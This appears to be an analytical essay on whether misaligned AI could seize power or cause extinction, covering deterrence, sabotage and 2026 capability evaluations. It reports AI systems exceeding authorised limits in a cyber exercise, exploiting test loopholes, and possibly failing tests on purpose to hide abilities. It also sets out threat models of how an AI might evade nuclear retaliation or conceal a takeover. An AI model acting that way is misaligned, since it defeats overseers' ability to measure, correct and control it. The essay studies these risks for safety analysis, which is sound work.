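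By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control: people must be able to set and change their goals; they must be able to see what is happening, decide what to do and act on it; they need enough power to deal with whatever gets in the way; and the parts of their system must not work against each other. An AI can damage any of these by accident. If faulty AI forecasts lead a city to send its ambulances to the wrong places, the city loses some control over its emergency services, even though the AI hasn't gained it.

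Control also comes in levels, and one group can have it while another doesn't. The same city may still control its budget, and the company that sold the forecasts may still control its product. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. This follows easily because their definition covers many small failures as well as large ones. Showing a threat to humanity would also require showing that people could permanently lose control over something they can't do without.

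### Whether misaligned AI is to blame

Many of these outcomes are not threats from a misaligned AI in the usual sense. In gradual disempowerment, every AI might do exactly what its owner asks. Criminals and governments do much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and a pure malfunction is by definition not misalignment. These cases therefore show that AI could threaten humanity even if nobody built a misaligned one, but not that a misaligned AI could do so without a decisive strategic advantage.

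The boundary is unclear, though. Bales imagines AIs that pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. If a government tells an AI to raise output and it does so by polluting the country, it has followed its instructions but produced a result its users would reject. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whether "intended" means what the users asked for or what they wanted.

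A misaligned AI could also take advantage of a decline it didn't cause. It might deliberately encourage people to rely on it, but it might not have to if competition is already making companies and governments hand their decisions to AI.

### Whether people would have time to respond

Slow harm should give people more time to notice and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. Jedlička argues that in reality people would form movements, fight over the technology and perhaps reverse course. Jedlička even expects fear of advanced AI to cause major upheavals before the AI arrives, much as a rumour about a bank can start a run that ruins it.

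The criticism is a bit unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says society's ability to correct itself shrinks as damage builds up. But Kasirzadeh's argument does have this gap. If most voters lose their jobs to AI, they have a strong reason to demand a share of the profits while they can still vote out a government that refuses. Opposition could also make things worse if it turned into civil war or drove governments to rely on AI police.

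People have to notice that they are losing control while they can still regain it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, in military settings, people might not detect subtle decreases in human control until they have already given up their authority. A decline that takes thirty years gives little protection if nobody notices it for the first twenty-five and reversing it takes ten.

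The loss may be especially hard to notice because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, formal authority could survive after real influence is gone. For example, a parliament might still meet and vote when no official knows how to carry out a law without the AI systems that the law is meant to restrain. Whether people sometimes succeed in overruling AI is a more useful test than whether they still have the legal right to do so.

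### Whether some AIs end up with the advantage anyway

Bales argues that accumulated crises would make a takeover easier. If a few governments or companies hold most of the power, an AI that works for one of them starts with a lot of power. If AIs already make most decisions, a group of them may need very little more power to take over. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to recognise and resist an attempt. An AI could therefore succeed with less ability, and because the attempt would be less risky, it wouldn't have to want power as much. In the earlier formula for when an AI should act, p would rise even if the AI didn't improve.

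Gradual disempowerment could also give AI systems a decisive strategic advantage. If people could not take back control from these systems even when they all wanted to, the systems could probably defeat them in an open conflict. By Carlsmith's definition, the AIs would then hold the advantage collectively, even if they never used it or never coordinated. People would have given up control before the AIs gained the advantage, whereas in Bostrom's argument people lose control because an AI has already gained it.

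This doesn't happen in every case. If a few people own AIs that remain loyal to them, those people hold the advantage over everyone else. If civilisation collapses as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the data centres lose power and there may be no AI left to hold an advantage.

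## 2025 to 2026: What an advantage over nuclear-armed states would require

An AI that set out to dominate the world would have to deal with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), and a government facing conquest might well fire them. In a passage collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Specialists in nuclear strategy have since examined this claim, but mostly with states in mind, so their conclusions apply only partly to a misaligned AI.

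### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It seems to have had a decisive advantage, but it never used the bombs to rule the world.

The historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945 and influenced military planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of attacking first.

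But restraint is only part of the explanation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one plan called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities and allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers. The planners had no reliable information about the American stockpile, which at the time held nine bombs. If 35% of the bombers had been lost, about six bombs would have reached their targets. Six bombs could have killed a huge number of people, but the Soviet Union would still have had a large army within reach of western Europe. Whatever its leaders wanted, the United States didn't have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition at that point.

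Pimpale puts the period of greatest American advantage between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union had no practical way to hit back, though the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly for most of that time. President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war because of the deaths it would cause, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It isn't clear that such a war would have led to domination either. Documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials repeatedly concluded that nuclear weapons would not force the Soviet Union to surrender.

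The United States had the bomb years before it had enough bombs to make its advantage decisive, so the monopoly is a poor example of a decisive advantage going unused. It better illustrates how long a breakthrough can take to become decisive. An AI that invented a new weapon would face the same delay unless it could also produce the weapon quickly. Eisenhower's objection is less reassuring, because a misaligned AI might not care how many people died.

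### Stricter definitions

Under Pimpale's definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage must be able, on its own, to stop every rival from developing stronger technology than it has, while continuing to develop its own. It must also be plausibly willing to use the advantage. The definition can be met without a war. In one of Pimpale's examples, an enforceable treaty sets up a single international AI project and punishes countries that leave, so the countries leading the project hold the advantage collectively.

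The part about technology fits an AI well, because people who could still build rival AIs would remain a threat to it. That part also excludes an AI that stops running soon after it kills everyone, since it can't keep developing technology. The part about willingness fits only a state, because an AI might not need anyone's approval.

Patell and Guest use a definition from forthcoming work by Coates: getting one's way across all levers of power indefinitely. This is a sensible test of whether one state dominates the others, because states use trade, diplomacy and alliances as well as force. It also fits an AI that rules through human governments, but it makes little sense for one that has killed everybody, because nobody is left to influence. An AI might meet the "indefinitely" requirement more easily than a state, because a government's aims can change whenever its leaders do.

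The choice of definition also affects forecasts. Coates concludes that a country with sole possession of powerful AI would probably not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives about a 70% chance that some country will gain one, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. But Torges counts any edge large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else, so the two forecasts may differ less than they seem to.

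Torges adds that the capabilities a misaligned AI would need for a takeover could also let whoever controls an aligned AI take over. But capabilities that let a government dominate its rivals might not be enough for a misaligned AI, because the government already has an army, a tax system and millions of people who follow its orders. A misaligned AI would have to gain these or do without them.

### What deterrence rests on

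Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. That threat deters an attacker only if some of the defender's weapons would survive the first attack, the defender's leaders are able and willing to fire them, and the attacker cares about the damage. An attacker can defeat the deterrent by breaking any one of these conditions.

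The policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed the first condition in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be a disaster. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which they can hide under netting or surround with decoys. An attacker would have to destroy all these weapons at nearly the same moment, without a rehearsal.

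Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks on the road, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is about 33%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance against each.

Missile defence could make up for a few misses, but current systems are weak. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at an incoming missile would give about a 96% chance of stopping it, but there are only enough interceptors to do this for 11 missiles. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%, assuming again that the results are independent.

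Pimpale thinks AI could change this by the mid-2030s, mostly by making military equipment cheaper. His example in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, the country building missiles can easily afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other country's missiles still cost $1 million, defence becomes much cheaper than attack. A country might then afford about 100,000 interceptors in space, along with enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once a country had a big enough lead in AI, and that only the United States and China could attempt it.

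Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more sceptical, because the other side would respond. It could build more decoys or drive its missile trucks faster, and neither requires advanced AI. They accept that a fast takeoff could create a dangerous period if AI improved faster than the defenders could adapt. Even then, a president would have to trust an untested system enough to risk the country's survival on it.

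A misaligned AI could hardly build 100,000 interceptors in secret. It would probably need to work through a superpower, for example as the trusted designer of its missile defences, and wait for people to build the interceptors. It couldn't count on money alone to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but little ability to coerce it.

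The second condition, that leaders can and will retaliate, is also hard to eliminate by force. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a counterattack automatically if its leaders were dead.

Persuasion might work better. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes an attacker that takes a little at a time, never enough to make nuclear war seem worthwhile. This is risky because nobody knows exactly which demand would be too much. According to the post, leaders with their own AI advisers would probably resist manipulation fairly well, but that assumes the advisers are loyal to them.

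A country might also put AI in charge of retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. An attacker would then gain less by killing the country's leaders, but a misaligned AI might not retaliate when it was supposed to, or might launch the missiles when no one had attacked.

### An attacker with no population

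A misaligned AI is most likely to escape the third condition, that the attacker minds the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of a nuclear first strike that shows how much this matters. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself. The attacker breaks even when

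πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so attacking is worthwhile if

π > (D + I) / (V + D).

Suppose V is 100 and I is 10, which are invented numbers. A state that would lose its cities might put D at 1,000 and would need about a 92% chance of preventing retaliation. An AI that expected to lose very little might put D at 20 and would need only a 25% chance.

A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, because the surviving 1% could restore the rest from backups. The post's author agrees that such an AI would need a much smaller lead before it was willing to strike. A state that cares about its citizens needs to win with almost no losses.

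But a backup needs a working computer to run on. A retaliatory strike would typically hit cities, factories and infrastructure, which an AI without its own industry would depend on for power, chips and repairs. For a human-level system that relies on people to keep it running, D might therefore be almost as high as it is for a state.

D would fall as the AI gained robots and factories that could survive without people. Nuclear deterrence may therefore work fairly well against an early misaligned AI but poorly against a later one. It would also work poorly against an AI that didn't care whether it survived or that expected people to destroy it anyway.

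A misaligned AI could also escape nuclear deterrence without destroying any missiles. A government can target a rival state's capital, but the AI might be running in data centres in the government's own country and in several friendly ones. Threatening to bomb them would mean threatening its own citizens and allies. An AI that acted secretly might face no retaliation, because its victims might blame another country.

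### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival AI project that came close to a "strategic monopoly", meaning a level of power that overturns the nuclear balance and gives one state complete control. The paper distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its opponents in other ways but can't stop them from using nuclear weapons.

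Rivals have reason to interfere because a superintelligence could threaten their survival, whether the leading state uses it against them or loses control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to start with spying and then secretly damage the training of new models. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then missile strikes. Each state would know that its project was vulnerable, so none would dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction.

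A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could still sabotage the site while it was being built, bribe or blackmail its staff, or threaten something else the state cared about.

Fear of a rival's weapon has led people to consider drastic measures. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases do not show that people usually take such measures.

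In a model by Patell and Guest, a state that fears a rival's future advantage refrains from preventive war only if

p ≤ c / V,

where p is the chance that the rival would use the advantage to destroy its sovereignty, c is the cost of war now and V is the cost of losing its sovereignty. If losing its sovereignty would be 20 times as bad as war, it attacks once p exceeds 5%. It doesn't matter whether a decisive advantage is really possible, as long as the state believes that it is. Experts still disagree widely about how likely preventive war would be in practice.

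All this assumes that rivals can tell when a project is getting close. In 1949, British and American aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive traces from the first Soviet atomic bomb test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials still refused to believe their monopoly was over. Rivals will probably have no comparable physical test for whether an AI has passed a dangerous threshold.

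Foreign governments will find it much harder to identify a dangerous AI project if the AI hides its progress. Spies who read a company's messages learn what its staff believe about their model. If the model has been deliberately failing tests, both the staff and the spies underestimate it, and foreign governments may then not act against the project that most needs stopping.

Secret sabotage could even help conceal such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict, so developers may not realise that someone has interfered. Developers who know that foreign agents might be damaging their models could also blame sabotage when a model is deliberately underperforming.

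Rivals could avoid part of this problem by monitoring hardware, because an AI can hide its abilities much more easily than it can hide the data centre it runs on. If governments agreed to limit the computing power used for training, the limit would apply regardless of how a model performed in tests. It would also stop some harmless projects, and it wouldn't help much if an AI found a way to improve without more hardware.

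Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI inspectors, which could check a foreign data centre's code without revealing its secrets. But an inspector, like any AI that guards another, might share the flaws of the model it was checking.

Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large, the dangerous models already exist. If one has copied itself elsewhere, destroying the original data centre won't stop it. The threat of sabotage may also encourage a misaligned AI to act sooner by making it riskier to wait. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for slowing projects than for dealing with an AI that is already hiding its abilities and planning to take over.

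### RAND's study of extinction

Deterrence protects states from conquest, but an AI might try to kill everyone without conquering anyone. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer 2025) describes a study of whether it could succeed, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether nuclear war, disease or climate change could kill every human. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone or estimate how likely it was to happen.

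They concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat, though killing everyone would still be extremely hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. Leaving only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion would require killing 99.99995% of people, and the AI would also have to find those who had isolated themselves. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths is only about 0.1% of humanity.

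The team thought that ordinary climate change was unlikely to kill everyone, but that deliberately producing very powerful greenhouse gases on a large scale could make the planet uninhabitable. That would take an industrial effort, which people would have a chance to notice.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control of the physical systems that would carry it out
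- the ability to persuade people to help and to keep the plan hidden
- the ability to survive without people

The last matters because the AI would probably have to continue the attack after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study concluded AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people gave it a harmful goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

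The study covers only known methods, so it can't rule out ones a superintelligence might invent. But it makes vague claims about extinction harder to defend, because anyone who thinks an AI could kill everyone must now explain how it would kill the last few thousand people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI that already controlled the world could kill the survivors whenever it liked. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good reply, but it assumes the AI has already defeated humanity, whereas Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could kill people who were free to hide and fight back.

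### Domination without extinction, and the reverse

If an AI dominates the world first, it can cause human extinction much more easily, but it won't necessarily do so. It might leave people alive because it needs their work, or because killing them isn't worth the trouble. It could dominate the world before it could survive alone, since people could keep running its power stations and making its chips. In this respect, domination requires less than extinction does on Vermeer's list.

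In other ways, ruling people requires more than destroying them, because the AI has to keep them from rebelling or building another AI. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still couldn't impose its political preferences on them. An AI that only wanted to destroy humanity wouldn't have to govern anyone. It wouldn't even have to survive its own attack if the attack reached every person on Earth, although RAND's findings suggest that reaching everyone would be difficult.

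Nuclear weapons may deter an AI that wants to rule the world and needs its cities and factories, but they are much less useful against one that wants to destroy them, because retaliation would help it do so.

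## 2026: Which of the required capabilities AI systems have shown

As of December 2026, AI systems have shown some of the abilities that most takeover scenarios give them, but not others. Critics object that the argument takes these abilities for granted, and that objection now applies only to the abilities that AI systems haven't shown.

### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

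AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the hardest of these in every completed run, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168, so a million dollars would pay for roughly 6,000 attempts. (Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. They are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.)

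The test was easier than a real attack, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. This matters little to the argument about takeover, because a misaligned AI might be running inside the company that built it, where the safeguards may not apply.

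The absence of defenders matters much more, because an AI preparing a takeover has to stay hidden, perhaps for years, and breaking into a network is a different skill from staying unnoticed in one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gives some evidence that these skills don't improve together. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most of what Irregular tested, but on "evasion" tasks it scored 52% against the older model's 51%.

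Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the top difficulty group, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. The difficulty groups are only rough predictions, as GPT-6 Astra solved more of the "hard" challenges (39%) than the "medium" ones (30%).

AI can now break into a reasonably secure network, at least if nobody is defending it. That would be a large part of escaping from a data centre, but it would help much less in defeating an army, because most of an army's weapons aren't online.

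### AI research

In Bostrom's scenario, AI research is the most important ability, because an AI that is good at it can give itself the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

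Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these figures probably don't describe research as a whole. They may also understate the improvement, because people tend to give agents harder tasks once they succeed at easier ones.

A 46% success rate is very useful in ordinary research, where people can throw the failures away, but it would be much less useful to a weak AI carrying out a secret plan, where a failure would give it away. If a plan has ten steps of this difficulty and each has to work the first time, the chance of completing it is about 0.04%. If the AI can try each step three times, the chance rises to about 18%, assuming generously that later attempts aren't likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

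METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its main report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard for outsiders to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

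These numbers give a rough idea of how close AI is to Bostrom's crossover, where the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort that improves it. Suppose progress used to be one unit a year and is now two. If AI is responsible for between half and all of the extra unit, it is responsible for 25% to 50% of current progress. If progress has tripled, the same reasoning gives 33% to 67%. So AI may be near the crossover, but it probably hasn't gone far past it. (This ignores whatever help AI gave before October 2025. It also treats human and AI contributions as separate, when each currently depends on the other.)

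Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

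### Long-term planning

The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* carries out a plan lasting more than two years, and no test of current models comes close to that. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

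METR often describes a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours on software tasks for the leading model in March. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025, though the pace may have picked up since. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of full-time work, in a bit more than four years. If it doubled every four months, this would take about two and a half years. A model might therefore complete a year-long software task half the time by 2030, or by 2028 if progress is faster.

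This is a long extrapolation from a noisy estimate of 12 hours, which had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. It also concerns software, where a computer can usually check the answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

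This gap exists because models are easier to train on tasks where a program can reward correct answers. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems this way, but not nearly as easily on tasks where nobody agrees on what counts as success, or where it takes a year to find out. A takeover is an extreme case, because an AI can't practise it a thousand times and learn from the results. If any of the required abilities lags far behind the rest, it may well be this one.

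But a takeover plan also includes a lot of ordinary work whose results a computer can check, such as gaining access to a server or earning money. Irregular's tests included ten long scenarios in which a model had to plan, adapt and recover from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In every scenario, though, somebody else had chosen a clear objective for it.

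### Persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. This roughly human-level persuasion would be enough for some takeover scenarios but not others. *AI 2027* claims that its scenario requires only the political skills of a corporate lobbyist. Persuading a head of state to start a war would take much more skill.

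Such experiments don't tell us much about high-stakes persuasion. Volunteers risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so the results may overstate how easily an AI could persuade a general to take the much greater risk of giving it control of an army. The results may also understate an AI's influence, because the AI in an experiment is usually a stranger. A minister who had received good advice from an AI every day for three years would already trust it, so the AI might not need to be unusually persuasive.

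### Physical work and survival without people

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since done fairly well in Irregular's long scenarios, which required recovering from setbacks, but these scenarios involved only computers.

Mistakes matter more for an AI that has to run machines without people, because other robots would have to correct a robot's mistakes and repair it, which human workers could otherwise do. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time. It would complete the repair without a mistake only about 36% of the time. It could try again if the mistake hadn't broken anything.

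An AI that wanted to survive without people would also have to replace the rest of human industry, but AI systems in 2026 still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

The ability to spread is different from this kind of independence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers. A model that could do this well might be very hard to switch off, but all its copies would still run on hardware that people maintain. It could gain what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage long before it could safely do without humans.

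### Molecular design

Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to design molecular factories, and it is hard to say how to test this ability. AISI can tell whether a model has broken into a network, but nobody could check a design for a diamondoid factory by building it, since titotal found that people hadn't managed to build even a simple diamond structure piece by piece. AI might get much better at the underlying chemistry without anyone knowing whether it was good enough to design such a factory.

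There is more evidence about biology. Bengio and colleagues say that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests didn't demonstrate that the models could do this, and helping a novice is much easier than inventing something that no expert can make. But help with known weapons would matter for a catastrophe on Sotala's scale even if nanotechnology turned out to be impossible.

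### Whether models are biding their time

Bostrom's argument also assumes that an AI can behave well for strategic reasons. To do this, it has to understand its situation, hide its goal for a long time and recognise when it has become strong enough to act. Matthew Barnett has observed that language models don't appear to be biding their time in this way.

Barnett's observation that models don't appear to be biding their time is reasonable evidence about a model that would be bad at hiding its plans, because somebody would probably have caught it by now. It is much weaker evidence about a model that would hide them well, since that model wouldn't appear to be biding its time either. The observation is therefore most reassuring about weaker models, which people already had less reason to worry about.

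Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, affecting real people and organisations. An AI that was waiting for the right moment to act would have avoided this, because it led to published investigations. The incident therefore fits Barnett's observation, but it isn't very reassuring, because it shows that a model can ignore its limits without a long-term plan.

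Small failures can also work as warnings. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. An early, clumsy takeover attempt would be a useful warning to its survivors if they responded in a similar way.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so good behaviour is harder to interpret and developers could miss a dangerous ability before they release a model.

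A model that behaves well only under observation has to be able to tell when it is being observed, so this is one of the abilities that Bostrom's argument requires. However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without scheming.

How much the suspicion matters depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary conversations, so a figure from tests alone isn't enough to judge it. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of tests and also in 90% of ordinary conversations. It can hardly tell the two apart, so a policy of behaving well whenever it suspects a test would make it behave well nearly all the time. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, developers may learn very little from its behaviour in tests about what it does elsewhere.

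Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Models do well on various alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught them to score well on those benchmarks.

### What "not yet shown" can support

If developers can't be confident about what their models would do with more power, they have to rely heavily on the models being unable to get it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July because the company's models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

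In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

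A critic can soundly use the objection about undemonstrated capabilities to argue that current models can't take over. If a takeover requires an ability that these models lack and nothing can replace, they can't take over, whatever their goals. The critic has to identify only one such ability.

Even this argument about the present depends on how well the tests measure AI systems' abilities. As with good behaviour in a sandbox, failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a model is safe if the tasks are too easy to reveal the ability or the model fails on purpose. METR's tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

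The argument also depends on which abilities are necessary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about this. Vermeer thinks an AI would need to be able to survive without people to cause extinction. Sotala thinks a single crucial capability could be enough for a catastrophe. Karnofsky argues that AIs with ordinary human ability would be enough if there were enough copies of them. A model that couldn't maintain a power station would not meet Vermeer's condition but might still meet the other two.

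Current models' failures are weak evidence about what future models will be able to do, unless there is also an argument that progress will stop before AI gains the missing ability. A score of zero doesn't show how soon a later model will succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so it had not shown that it could break into that network, but its successors succeeded on every attempt.

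Forecasters who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the leading time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. The best model's horizon was about five hours at the time. By early March the estimate for the best model had jumped to 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. Even if the horizon then doubled only every seven months, it would pass 30 hours by the end of the year.

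Bengio and colleagues say shortages of data or energy could slow AI progress or bring it to a plateau before 2030, though they think it is also plausible that progress continues at the recent rate or accelerates dramatically. Progress could also stop short of the missing abilities because judgement is hard to train. That explanation fits METR's results well, but the difficulty would have to persist as models improve. A prediction that AI will gain the missing abilities needs support too, because a trend that has lasted several years can still end.

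The objection is strongest against nanotechnology, because diamondoid factories are physically impossible if Smalley was right. It is weaker against robot industry, which needs existing machines to become much more reliable and numerous.

The argument that AI lacks the required capabilities is weakest against the route in which people come to depend on its services. AI already does useful work, and switching it off could become too disruptive even if it gained no new capabilities. The remaining steps are mostly human decisions, including decisions by armies, and no test of a model can show whether people will make them.
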